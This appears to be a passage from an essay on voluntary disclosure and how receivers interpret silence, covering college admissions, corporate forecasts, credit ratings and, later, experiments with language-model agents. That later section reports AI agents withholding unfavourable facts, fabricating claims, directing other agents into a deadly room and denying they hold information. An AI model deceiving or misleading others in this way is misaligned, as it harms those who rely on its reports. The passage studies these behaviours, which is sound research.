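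Disclosure was often vague as well. Of the schools that mentioned a ranking, 72% left out details that would have made it less flattering. Some wrote "top 20" when they ranked 20th, or "top-ranked" when they led only a regional list, and others cited an old ranking without the current one. A sceptical reader would assume the worst, as the buyer does in Grossman's apple example, and read "top 20" as 20th, but the schools presumably expected most readers to be less careful.

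Boasting can also backfire. In *False Modesty*, Harbaugh and To ask whether people may treat showing off good news as bad news. One of their examples is that economists tend to avoid titles such as "Doctor" and "Professor" in voicemail greetings and course outlines.

### Applicants who hid good scores

The silent senders in all these cases may have known what they were doing, but many applicants to American colleges who withheld test scores apparently did not. During the pandemic, colleges that had required a standardised test (the SAT or ACT) made it optional, and several kept the policy afterwards. Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine (2025), in *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants*, studied Dartmouth, a highly selective college, where 46% of applicants under the optional policy withheld their scores.

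The study is unusual because the researchers could see test scores that applicants had withheld from Dartmouth's admissions officers. Many students have their scores sent to a college when they take the test, and some later ask the college not to use them. The researchers had these scores for about 5,000 of the 26,000 applicants who withheld theirs, so they could compare applicants who disclosed their scores with applicants who withheld similar ones. The next table covers those who scored between 1450 and 1490 out of 1600.

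| Applicants scoring 1450 to 1490 | Admitted when they submitted the score | Admitted when they withheld it |
|---|---|---|
| Less advantaged | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| First in their family to attend college | 8.1% | 2.8% |
| Not the first in their family | 3.6% | 2.6% |

"Less advantaged" covers applicants who were the first in their family to attend college, came from a neighbourhood with below-median income, or attended a high school in one of the most deprived areas. Among all such applicants with a score of at least 1420, the estimated chance of admission was 10.2% if they submitted the score and 2.9% if they withheld it. Applicants with low scores did slightly better by withholding them.

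Admissions officers read a score in the light of the applicant's background. A 1400 from a school where few students reach 1200 impressed them far more than one from a wealthy suburb. Applicants could not easily know this, but they could find out that the median enrolled student had scored 1520 and that a quarter had scored below 1440, so a 1400 looked weak to them. About half of applicants with scores from 1400 to 1440 submitted them, and the share was similar across backgrounds, although less advantaged applicants had far more to gain.

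Unraveling therefore requires the sender to know how the receiver will interpret its evidence, which is an unstated assumption in the five-grade example. The Dartmouth applicants knew their scores but misjudged how the admissions office would value them. A small operator whose agent scores 0.7 on a safety test could make the same mistake. If the operator knows only that the agents a hotel chain usually hires average 0.8, it may hide a score that the chain would have found impressive for a new agent.

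The estimates assume that the 5,000 applicants were typical of everyone who withheld the same score and had a similar background, and that the spread of scores among applicants stayed the same when the test became optional. Applicants who submitted a score may also have had stronger applications in other respects, which would exaggerate the benefit of submitting. But results from the years when everyone had to submit a score are consistent with the estimates. In those years, Dartmouth admitted 8.0% of less advantaged applicants with scores from 1400 to 1440 and 3.8% of other applicants in that range.

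The mistake does not mean that the policy hurt less advantaged applicants as a group. Using 2018 to 2021 data from the largest American application platform, *Test-Optional College Admissions* found that elite colleges enrolled more students with lower scores and high grades after tests became optional, many of them from lower-income families or the first in their family to attend college. Both findings can be true, as Sacerdote and colleagues also think, since some of the places that high scorers lost by withholding their scores may have gone to lower scorers from similar backgrounds.

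In another study, reported by Higher Ed Dive, applicants were more likely to send scores to test-optional colleges whose statements indicated that scores were still important. Many colleges had promised not to hold a missing score against anyone, and applicants seem to have believed them. Those who withheld their scores and enrolled had scores that averaged only around the 19th percentile of the college's earlier classes, so withholding a score was, on average, a sign of a low one. At Dartmouth, though, withholding scores also hid some of the applicants admissions officers most wanted to find.

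## Has voluntary disclosure been complete in financial markets?

Companies disclose much less than full unraveling would require. Managers published an earnings forecast in only about a third of the 19,060 yearly observations mentioned earlier.

Financial markets are a demanding test of the theory. Many of the receivers are professionals, share prices respond within minutes, and Rule 10b-5, an American securities rule, lets investors sue over misleading statements. Firms must also report their earnings later, so researchers can estimate what a silent manager probably knew. But a manager may have nothing to add to what analysts already expect, so silence alone does not contradict the theory. The more important questions are how many silent managers are hiding something and whether investors judge them correctly.

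### Does bad news arrive late?

If managers announce good news immediately but save up bad news, the bad news should come out in larger amounts at a time. Suppose a firm gets three pieces of good news that would each raise its share price by 1%, and three pieces of bad news that would each lower it by 1%. If the manager saves up the bad news and announces it all together, investors see three rises of 1% and one fall of 3%.

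Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, studied share prices around events such as dividend cuts and management forecasts. They found that prices fell more on bad news than they rose on good news, and concluded that managers on average delay bad news. Leaks would add to this asymmetry, because leaked good news is already reflected in the price by the day of the announcement.

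The main objection is that researchers cannot see what managers privately knew, or when. Prices would show the same pattern if bad news were bigger than good news. A firm that cuts its dividend may be in serious trouble, while one that raises it may be doing only slightly better than last year. The pattern could also arise if investors react more strongly to losses than to gains.

Bao, Kim and colleagues, in *Do Managers Disclose or Withhold Bad News?*, tried to get around this by using unexplained short selling, a bet that a share price will fall, as a sign that a firm had bad news it had not announced. Their results also suggest that managers generally withhold bad news, less so when the firm is more exposed to lawsuits and more so when managers have stronger reasons to support the share price. This method can only find news that short sellers have discovered, so it may miss the bad news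 that managers hide best.

The timing of bad news also suggests that disclosure has been incomplete. Stanford GSB's *Peter DeMarzo* (2012) describes research which found that firms report good news quickly but hold bad news until there is bad news about the economy. Many firms report bad news after a market crash, but good economic news doesn't prompt a similar surge of good reports. This fits Jung and Kwon's point that bad news from other sources can prompt managers to disclose news that is less bad than investors fear.

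### How many silent managers are hiding something?

The evidence-uncertainty model offers a way to estimate this. Marinovic (2020), in *Estimating Disclosure Models*, assumes that managers' news follows a normal distribution. Let $p$ be the probability that a manager has news, $S$ the share of managers who stay silent, and $\tau$ the cut-off below which they hide their news, in standard deviations from what investors expected. Then

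$$S = (1-p) + p\,\Phi(\tau) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tau = -\frac{p\,\varphi(\tau)}{S}$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution. The first equation adds up managers with no news and managers hiding bad news. The second sets the cut-off equal to the average news of all silent managers, as in the earlier example with evenly spread scores. Each value of $p$ produces exactly one value of $S$, so the amount of silence reveals $p$. If 46% of managers are silent, for example, 76% have news and 29% of those hide it. Almost half of the silent managers are then hiding something.

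This result depends heavily on the assumed bell curve. Bertomeu, Liang and Marinovic (2022), in *A Primer on Structural Estimation in Accounting Research*, explain that the same rate of silence could arise if many managers have no news and a few withhold very bad news, or if few have no news and many withhold news just below the cut-off. Without an assumption about the distribution, 46% silence is consistent with any $p$ from 54% to almost 100%.

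Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic (2020), in *How often do managers withhold information?*, used two more facts about forecasts to narrow this down. The first is that a firm that publishes a forecast one year usually publishes one the next. Their model therefore allows a firm's access to news to persist from year to year. Silence from a firm that forecast last year is suspicious because the firm probably has news again, while a firm that has been silent for years may well have none.

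The second fact is the shape of the distribution of published forecasts. If managers cared only about the share price, they would publish no forecasts below a certain level, and if they ignored it, good and bad forecasts would be equally common. How lopsided the real distribution is therefore indicates how much the share price matters to managers, relative to any other reasons they have to disclose or stay silent.

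The table compares their estimates with a later study and with the simple model at the same amount of silence. The 29% in the last row is calculated from the other two figures in that row.

| Model | Managers who have news | Of these, managers who hide it | Silent managers who are hiding news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model with 46% silence | 76% | 29% | 47% |
| Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic | 65% | 17% | 24% |
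| *The dynamics of concealment* | about 50% | about 40% | about 29% |

The first two rows describe markets where managers stay silent equally often, but the richer model's estimate of strategic withholding is only about half as large. The richer model also implies that when investors become more sceptical of silence, managers' concern for the share price leads them to reduce strategic withholding by a third.

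The last row comes from *The dynamics of concealment* (Bertomeu, Marinovic and colleagues, 2022). Its model has no disclosure costs, but managers care about future share prices as well as the current one. A manager who publishes a forecast this year reveals that they have news, which makes investors more suspicious if the manager is silent next year. Managers therefore hide somewhat better news than they would if only the current price mattered. The study finds that 80% of firms manage information strategically and that these firms conceal it about 40% of the time. In the table, the 40% is taken as a share of the times when managers have news, since otherwise they would be hiding most of what they know.

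Withholding information increases investors' uncertainty by 3% in the 2020 study and by just under 8% in the 2022 one. But in every row of the table, more than half of silent managers have nothing to hide, so investors would be wrong to assume the worst about all of them.

A receiver could also use persistence to judge AI agents. If an operator published a safety result for each of an agent's last five versions but none for the current one, it probably has evidence about the current version that it hasn't published. Silence from an operator that has never published anything is harder to interpret.

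### Where the simple model fails

The simple model predicts that when a manager stays silent, investors' estimate equals the cut-off exactly, and that no manager discloses news worse than the cut-off. The bad forecasts mentioned earlier contradict the second prediction. The sample in Bertomeu and colleagues' *Random Disclosure Costs* shows how far off the model is. News here is the difference from what analysts expected, measured in standard deviations of actual earnings.

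| | Simple model | Estimate from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Average published forecast | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Average news of silent managers | −0.21 | −0.11 |
| Forecasts worse than the average news of silent managers | none | more than a third |

The first column applies Marinovic's equations to the observed amount of silence. The last entry in the second column is calculated from the fitted model with random disclosure costs. Silence is bad news in both columns, but about half as bad in the data as in the simple model.

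The −0.11 is the average news of silent managers, not a share price. Managers' news averages zero across all firms by assumption, so if the published forecasts average 0.21, the silent managers' news must average −0.11 to balance them. Investors should infer this average from silence. The structural studies assume that investors do so, and therefore cannot test whether real investors are naive.

Random disclosure costs can explain those bad forecasts, but the fitted model implies an average forecast of about 0.11, roughly half the real figure. This gap may arise because managers' forecasts are too optimistic, which would violate the assumption that whatever they disclose is true. It may also arise because disclosure costs depend on the news, whereas the estimates assume that they do not.

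If the only barrier to full disclosure is that investors don't know whether managers have evidence, the worst news that managers disclose equals investors' estimate after silence. A fixed disclosure cost makes the worst disclosed news better than that estimate by exactly the cost. *A Simple Structural Estimator of Disclosure Costs* (Cheynel and Liu, 2016) used this gap to estimate each firm's cost from its worst forecast, its average forecast and how often it published one. The estimated costs were higher for firms facing more actual or potential competition, as expected if managers worry about helping rivals.

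Some silence does not fit the idea of a cut-off. *No Reliance on Guidance* (Aghamolla, Corona and Zheng, 2019) reports that both high-performing and troubled companies withhold forecasts. It explains this as a form of countersignalling, in which managers of middling ability prove themselves with accurate forecasts, while the ablest do not need to. Fear of lawsuits can even make silence a good sign. In the model in *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016), the risk of being sued for hiding bad news crowds out disclosure of good news, because investors can infer from silence that nothing bad has happened.

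The simple model therefore does not fully describe company forecasts, but the data fit a version in which managers differ in whether they have news and in how much disclosure costs them. That support is limited, because a model with enough hidden costs and benefits can fit many patterns. The most convincing evidence for this version is that, according to the primer by Bertomeu and colleagues, markets react more negatively when a firm stops disclosing than when an already silent firm stays silent. Investors should react this way if they are considering how likely the manager is to have news.

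It is harder to tell whether investors react to silence by the right amount. A high share price after silence can have causes other than naive investors. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023) show in *Disclosing to Informed Traders* that shares can trade above the value of the firm's expected cash flows when some traders have private information and nobody knows whether the manager has any.

### Do investors notice when nothing happens?

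Mergers provide a cleaner test of how investors interpret silence. Months can pass before two companies complete an announced merger or call it off, and each week without news changes the odds of completion. Giglio and Shue (2013), in *No News is News*, studied 3,414 mergers paid for in cash and 1,963 paid for in shares, all announced between 1970 and 2010.

For cash deals, the estimated chance that a pending merger completes in a given week starts near zero, rises to about 7% around week 20 and returns to zero by the end of the first year. The pattern for share deals is similar, with a peak of about 8% in week 25. The chance that the companies call off the deal stays roughly constant. A merger still pending after ten months is therefore much less likely to complete soon than one still pending after five.

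Investors who knew this would build it into the price in advance, and average returns would not rise and fall with the chance of completion. If they underestimate the chance of completion in a given week, those who hold the target company's shares get a pleasant surprise on average:

$$\text{extra return} = \left(\frac{\text{offer price}}{\text{current price}} - 1\right) \times (\text{true chance} - \text{believed chance})$$

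For example, if the offer is $100, the shares trade at $92, and investors think the chance is 5% when it is really 7%, the extra return is 0.17% in one week.

Returns did rise and fall with the chance of completion. On cash deals they averaged 0.2% a week in the first few weeks and more than 0.4% around week 25, then fell sharply. Giglio and Shue worked out what investors must have believed to produce these returns. The implied beliefs moved in the right direction but varied 26% less than the true chances for cash deals and 27% less for share deals.

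They then tested a trading strategy that held deals only in the weeks when completion was most likely, based on patterns from earlier mergers. The table gives monthly returns adjusted for standard measures of risk.

| Weeks in which the strategy held the deal | Cash deals | Share deals |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks with a high chance of completion | 0.64% | 1.46% |
| Weeks with a low chance of completion | −0.06% | 0.17% |
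| All weeks | 0.38% | 1.09% |

Risk does not seem to explain the difference, because none of the risk measures varied much with the age of the deal. Trading conditions changed mainly in the first two weeks, too early to explain a pattern that lasts for months. Trading costs help explain why professionals have not eliminated the pattern. The strategy earned most on small, thinly traded deals, and realistic costs pushed its returns towards zero, although the difference between the two groups of weeks remained significant.

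These investors did better than the laboratory players who got no feedback, though the comparison is rough because the two studies measure different things. The players' guesses moved about 60% of the way from ignoring silence to interpreting it correctly, while the investors' beliefs showed about three quarters of the variation they should have. The merger study also has no sender hiding evidence, because a completed merger becomes public whether or not the companies want it to. Investors in that study partly neglected what they could learn from waiting, which makes it plausible that investors also underreact when a manager chooses to stay silent.

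### Publishing the better credit rating

A company that issues bonds can get ratings from several agencies and publish only the best. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp modelled this practice, known as ratings shopping, in 2009. In their model, each agency is honest and its ratings are right on average, but the published ratings are too high because issuers choose which ones to release.

The size of the bias depends on how much the agencies disagree. If their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one grade, the better of two ratings is 0.56 grades too high on average, and the best of three is 0.85 too high. If the standard deviation is a tenth of a grade, the better of two is only 0.06 grades too high. Issuers therefore gain more from shopping for ratings on complicated securities, which agencies find hard to judge, than on simple bonds. More competition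 between agencies makes the bias worse, because issuers have more ratings to choose from.

Investors in that model take the published rating at face value. Francesco Sangiorgi and Chester Spatt showed in 2017 that issuers may still publish ratings selectively when investors are fully rational. As with safety tests run in private, this happens only if investors do not know how many ratings an issuer has obtained. An issuer that bought only one rating then suffers because investors suspect it is hiding another.

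In 2013 John Griffin, Jordan Nickerson and Dragon Yongjun Tang found that collateralised debt obligations (bundles of loans and bonds) sold before the 2007 credit crisis defaulted more often if they had top ratings from both Moody's and Standard & Poor's than if they had a top rating from only one. This suggests that shopping was not the main problem with these securities. If it had been, those with only one top rating should have been riskier, because their issuers might have hidden a worse rating from the other agency. The agencies had also raised ratings above what their own models supported when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. Publishing every rating would not have been enough in that market, because the ratings themselves were inflated.

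## How do language-model agents disclose evidence and judge what is missing?

Researchers have set language models against each other in bargaining games, simulated markets and bluffing games, but no published experiment seems to have put them on both sides of the five-grade game. A 2026 paper co-written by Arshia Gharagozlou based a test of honesty on the standard economic model of cheap talk, which leaves out verifiable evidence. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) aims instead to make models imitate human players. The available results therefore come from games that only partly resemble disclosure. They also apply to particular model versions, and newer ones may behave differently.

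### Claims that a receiver can only partly check

The closest match is MixTalk, a game that Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, designed for pairs of language models. The sender plays a job applicant, a patient with an insurance claim or someone selling a used car. Each episode has four steps:

1. The sender learns the true values of 12 or 24 facts, most of them grades from 0 to 4. Half are checkable, such as a car's service record, and half are not, such as how gently the owner drove it.
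2. The sender states values for as many facts as it likes, truthfully or not, and pays a fee for each. It adds a short persuasive statement.
3. The receiver can check a few of the checkable claims. Each check costs something, and some checks are unreliable.
4. The receiver estimates every fact, including those the sender left out. Its payoff is its accuracy minus the cost of its checks.

The sender gains from the receiver's high estimates of some facts and correct estimates of others. If a fully reliable check contradicts one of the sender's claims, the sender loses all its gains from persuasion. Both sides know these rules and how the facts tend to be correlated.

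Five models played every combination of roles, with 90 episodes per pairing. *Omission* is the share of total importance held by the facts a sender left out, so 0.52 means just over half. *Pessimism* is how far below the usual average a receiver rated the omitted facts, weighted by importance. The table covers the games with 12 facts.

| Model | Omission as sender | Payoff as sender | Accuracy as receiver | Cost of checks | Payoff as receiver | Pessimism |
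|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.05 |

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that good senders tend to be poor receivers. This is true of four of the models, among which Kimi was the best sender and the weakest receiver, and Gemini was the weakest sender and one of the two best receivers. The pattern disappears if GPT-4.1 mini is included, because it was poor in both roles.

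The receivers also judged the sender about equally well, with accuracy between 0.83 and 0.86. Subtracting the cost of their checks from their accuracy gives their payoffs to within 0.01. GPT-4.1 mini came last because it checked far too much, not because it was easy to fool. Excessive checking is fairly easy to correct. Mahmud and colleagues gave Grok a summary of how often the most successful receivers had checked each kind of claim. In the games with 24 facts, this cut its checking costs by 19% and raised its payoff by 6.5%.

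All five models rated omitted facts slightly below average, but the pessimism measure can't show whether this was pessimistic enough, because it compares a receiver's estimates with the usual average, not with the true values of the omitted facts. A sender may also omit a fact just to save the fee, so an omission isn't necessarily bad news.

The results from games with 24 facts are more concerning. Senders left out 59% of the facts, weighted by importance, compared with 28% in the smaller games. If receivers had been equally suspicious of each omission, their total pessimism would have roughly doubled. Instead, it was between −0.02 and 0.00 for Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini. On average, these models filled the gaps with the usual value, like a receiver in the five-grade game who guesses 3 after silence.

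### When everything the sender shows is true

Senders in MixTalk can lie and often get away with it, so it is not a disclosure game. Mahmud and colleagues also ran one true disclosure game, in which the receiver got the correct value of every fact the sender chose to disclose. They tested only one pair of models in it, with Grok 4.1 Fast as sender and GPT-5 mini as receiver. The same pair also played a cheap-talk version, in which the sender could claim anything and the receiver could not check it.

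Grok fabricated and exaggerated much more in the cheap-talk version than in MixTalk. In the disclosure version it almost stopped fabricating and left out unfavourable facts instead, as the theory predicts. GPT-5 mini's estimates were most accurate in the disclosure version and least accurate in the cheap-talk version.

However, GPT-5 mini became more pessimistic as claims became less credible, so it was least suspicious of omissions in the disclosure version. Theory predicts that it should be most suspicious there, because a sender that cannot lie can hide a fact only by leaving it out. GPT-5 mini's behavior may be reasonable, since the facts are correlated and the good ones that Grok disclosed may have justified higher estimates of the rest. Still, this result does not suggest that GPT-5 mini drove the sender towards full disclosure.

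The prompts also encouraged omission by telling the sender to be persuasive and to give plausible reasons for anything it left out, such as privacy or a document that was not available yet. The experiment therefore shows that a model can hide bad facts when told to win, but not how often it would do so unprompted. Each excuse suggests to the receiver that the evidence may not exist. But the sender can give an excuse whether or not it is true, so the excuse alone should not change what the receiver believes.

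### Showing a secret when it seems safe

Senders may also withhold good evidence because they fear what the receiver will do with it. An NDAI agreement is meant to remove that fear by having the TEE delete the session if there is no deal. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park) tested whether language models respond to such protection. Ten models each played an agent selling an invention and answered a buyer's question about it, with a prompt that described one of four situations. Another model scored how much of the invention each reply revealed, from 0 to 1. With ten inventions and five repetitions, there were 2,000 runs.

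| What the agent learned about its surroundings | Average of ten models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No TEE | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| A TEE, with no proof | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| A TEE, with a passed attestation | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| A TEE, with a failed attestation | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

A bare claim of protection, which anyone could have written, raised disclosure by about half. Adding a passed attestation made almost no difference on average, but individual models reacted differently. Seven disclosed more, Sonnet 4.6 most of all, and three disclosed less, including GPT-4o, whose score fell by 0.53. GPT-5.2 barely changed. A failed attestation made every model disclose less than it did after the bare claim, with reductions ranging from 40% for Opus 4.6 to 99% for Grok 4.

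Bottazzi and Park conclude that models can detect danger but cannot reliably verify safety. Some of this asymmetry may be sensible. The model receives only a line of text reporting the result of a check, and a dishonest host would have reason to fake a pass but not a failure, so a failure is more believable. A pass would also add little if the model had already accepted the claim of protection. Neither explanation accounts for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which became much more guarded after a pass. Perhaps the mere mention of a security check made them more cautious.

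These reactions make silence harder to interpret. As discussed earlier, a refusal to disclose inside a trusted TEE should count against the sender. That inference is weaker if the sender runs on a model that becomes guarded whenever it sees an attestation, regardless of what its evidence shows.

The experiment used no real TEE or attestations and tested only one negotiation task. It also treated disclosure as a sign that the model felt secure, although a model may withhold information for other reasons, such as bargaining power. But an earlier trial by Bottazzi and Park in the board game Diplomacy points to the same conclusion. Models that could negotiate under NDAI protection exchanged fewer messages and formed fewer and weaker alliances than models that could not.

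Models can also disclose too much. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information* (Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu, 2026) tests them with the party game Chameleon, in which all players but one know a secret word. Each player has to hint at the word clearly enough to prove they know it, but not so clearly that the outsider can guess it. Models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the outsider but gave away the secret, and they won far less often than even trivial strategies would. An agent needs the same skill to prove its safety to a stranger without revealing its list of weaknesses.

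### Whether models look for safety evidence

A receiver often has to ask for evidence before it can judge what is missing. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) gave four models the job of launching a system in a field such as healthcare or cybersecurity. They could inspect safety evidence first or launch at once. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed launch lost 150 and a cancelled launch earned nothing. When a named report was directly available, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it in 96% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72%, GPT-5.5 in 68% and o3 in 48%.

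Inspection depended strongly on how serious a problem might be. o3 inspected in 15% of runs when the possible problem was negligible and in 89% when it was severe. The probability of a problem mattered much less. Opus almost always inspected, and for the other three models, raising the probability from 10% to 70% increased inspection by 13 to 21 percentage points.

A short calculation shows why that response seems too weak. Suppose any problem would make the launch fail, and inspection reveals it in time to cancel. If a problem has probability $p$ and inspection costs $c$ points, looking gains

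$$150p - c$$

points on average. At a cost of 30, that is a loss of 15 points when $p$ is 10% and a gain of 75 when it is 70%. The models talked as if they were doing this sum. Almost all their explanations weighed expected gains and losses, but their decisions did not follow the probability closely.

In a separate set of 50 scenarios, all four models always looked when looking lost them no points. When it lost them 60 points, Opus 4.8 looked in 72% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 33%, Sonnet 4.6 in 32% and o3 in 18%. By the formula, giving up 60 points to look is worthwhile only if a problem is more than 40% likely, so some of the decisions not to look were reasonable.

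Naming a report in the prompt, rather than mentioning only background records, changed decisions in borderline cases but made no difference in most scenarios. Tafveez took some cases in which a model had skipped the evidence and replaced the vague records with a named report that might exist. This changed between 48% and 80% of the decisions, depending on the model. Receivers may therefore be more likely to ask for safety evidence if they know what it is called.

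Models usually acted sensibly on what they found. When a finding called for cancelling the launch, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 always cancelled, GPT-5.5 did so in 94% of cases and o3 in 88%. They did worse at deciding whether to look, even though the prompt explicitly offered that choice and listed the costs and payoffs. In a real exchange, a receiver would first have to notice that something was missing.

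### Warnings from an informed agent

In *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), four agents choose among four rooms. Three hold food and one is deadly. An agent alone in a food room scores 2, two agents sharing one score 1 each, and agents in larger groups score 0. An agent in the deadly room loses 1. One agent knows which room is deadly and can tell the others only through cheap talk. The others do not know that any agent has this information.

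Eight models each played the informed agent in 49 games. Casey and colleagues classified the informed agent's behaviour as deceptive in 73% of all games, using a broad definition that includes staying silent. The rate was 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Grok mostly withheld what it knew, while the two Claude models mostly proposed the deadly room to somebody else.

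Honest warnings helped only a little. At least one agent entered the deadly room in 81% of the games in which the informed agent named it, compared with 95% of the other games. Agents that questioned an honest warning entered the room 44% of the time, compared with 21% for those that did not. Doubting the warnings was reasonable, because an agent that wants a food room to itself has a reason to lie about where the danger is.

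In another version, all four agents learned from the prompt that one of them knew which room was deadly, but not which agent it was. Deception fell sharply for six of the eight models, including from 90% to 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Opus 5. Honest warnings also became much more effective. Somebody entered the deadly room in 88% of the honest games in the original version, but in only one of 229 in the new one.

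This is the closest thing to a test of evidence uncertainty in language models. In the original version, an agent that hears nothing has no reason to suspect that anyone is hiding information. Once all the agents know that the information exists, they have reason to be suspicious if nobody shares it. Judging from the transcripts, the uninformed agents then pressed the informed one to identify itself.

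Even under pressure, Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 still deceived the others in most games. False statements, almost absent before, appeared in 42 games, and in 39 of these the informed agent denied having the information. A rebooking agent could deny having test results in the same way, and signatures would not expose the lie.

The prompts told every agent to maximise its score and told the informed agent that its knowledge was secret, so models may have regarded deception as part of the game, and the rates could be quite different with other prompts. A side experiment with Qwen3.6-27B also suggests that receivers doubt long warnings less often than short ones, even though a dishonest agent can write a long warning just as easily. After one kind of honesty treatment, the model gave long warnings and 4% of the listening agents voiced doubt, compared with 37% after another kind, when it gave one-line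 warnings.

### Do models reason from the other side's motive?

Receivers are sceptical of silence because of the sender's motive, as Grossman's buyer is. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, tested GPT-5.1 in a market where motives can be worked out from prices. A consumer is equally likely to have a small or a big problem, and only the expert can tell which. A small treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only a small problem, while a big treatment costs 6 and solves either. Solving the problem is worth 10 to the consumer, and staying out of the market is worth 1.6.

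In one version, consumers can verify which treatment they received, so the expert has to charge the matching price. A self-interested expert then provides whichever treatment has the higher margin. Experts with no special instructions charged about 4 for the small treatment and 7 for the big one, leaving margins of 2 and 1. Consumers should therefore have expected the small treatment every time, with an average payoff of 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1, and stayed away, but all of them went to an expert.

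Experts instructed to maximise their own payoff charged about 5 and 9. These prices gave them equal margins, which in theory removes the reason to cheat, but no consumer came. The consumers lost nothing by staying away, since these experts often planned to cheat anyway, but the margins cannot have been their reason. Erlei and Meub conclude that GPT-5.1 consumers looked at price levels and ignored incentives. Verifiability therefore did little to help them, even over 16 rounds.

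Bargaining experiments show similar credulity. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) describes games in which buyers and sellers haggled over groceries. In some games, only one side knew the other's price limit. GPT-5.2 rated the transcripts for honesty and credulity on scales from 0 to 4. On the honesty scale, 1 meant making misleading but technically true statements and 2 meant withholding information without misleading. Informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 for all five models tested: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B. On the credulity scale, 2 meant judging claims critically and 3 meant tending to trust them. Uninformed agents averaged between 2.2 and 2.7.

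In a study by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the informed agents gained nothing from misleading the others. When only the seller knew both price limits, Sonnet 4.6 buyers still got 70% of the gains from trade. Training agents to earn more made them better bargainers but less honest. Neither side had any verifiable evidence, so the scores measure the agents' trust in claims they could not check, not how they would interpret a missing certificate.

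In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), sellers misrepresented fewer sales when they could back their claims with a deposit. GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. A seller could make a profit of 6 dollars by passing off a low-quality product as high-quality, compared with 4 dollars for an honest high-quality sale. When only customer ratings restrained sellers, they misrepresented about 46 of 357 sales per run. This fell to 14 of 462 when sellers could attach a warrant, an 8-dollar deposit that they lost if a buyer successfully challenged the claim. Lying under a warrant is less profitable than honesty once buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims.

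With only five runs per condition, the size of the effect is uncertain. In further runs, where sellers could message each other and faced financial pressure, ratings alone kept misrepresented sales to between 7 and 10 per run. Offering a product without a warrant is also a way of staying silent, but Lei and colleagues compared whole markets, not how buyers judged products with and without a warrant.

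### Credentials that fail to arrive

An agent can also appear to withhold a credential because its model made a mistake during the exchange. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues tested this with four OpenAI models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. For each model, they repeated the process of issuing credentials within a company 100 times in each of two software frameworks, and the mutual check between companies ten times.

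Completion rates varied widely. GPT-4.1 completed the exchange between companies almost every time. It issued credentials reliably in one framework but usually failed in the other, although the instructions were nearly the same. Some agents lost data they had already received, and others kept waiting for a message that was not coming. In several cases the model dropped or misspelled a field when copying the credential, which invalidated the signature. In one run, both agents agreed that only one of them needed to authenticate, contrary to their instructions.

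These failures create evidence uncertainty even if every agent has a credential. Suppose an exchange fails one time in ten, whatever the sender's safety score. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this is the earlier example with $p = 0.9$. The receiver should rate a silent sender at 0.24, and about a third of silent senders are not withholding anything. A second request takes little effort, and if failures are independent, the chance that both exchanges fail is only one in a hundred. The estimate for a sender that is still silent then drops to 0.09.

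Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues plan to have ordinary software copy and route credentials, so that the model only decides what to share and how to interpret what it receives. This should prevent most of the accidental failures. Newer models would probably also have fewer of them, but confirming this would require a new test.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would need little more than the five-grade game, with one model as the sender and another as the receiver. Ordinary software would deliver the certificates, so neither model could forge or miscopy them. At first, neither model could add text, because an excuse would mix unverified claims with the evidence.

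The experiment would mainly measure how far the receiver's guesses after silence move from 3 towards the right answer. For comparison, people move about 60% of the way without feedback. Low guesses alone would not prove that a model understands what silence implies, because it might distrust silent senders in every situation. The experiment should therefore vary why senders are silent and tell the receiver the rules each time.

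| Why senders are silent | Right guess after silence |
|---|---|
| A program hides certificates at random | 3 |
| Half of senders have no certificate, and the rest choose | 2.57 in equilibrium |
| A program hides grades 1 to 3 and shows 4 and 5 | 2 |
| Every sender has a certificate and chooses | 1 in equilibrium |

A fully naive receiver would guess 3 in every row, and a blindly suspicious one would guess 1. Only a receiver that works out which senders stay silent would change its guess from row to row. When models play the senders, the right guess is the average of the grades they withhold, which may differ from the equilibrium value.

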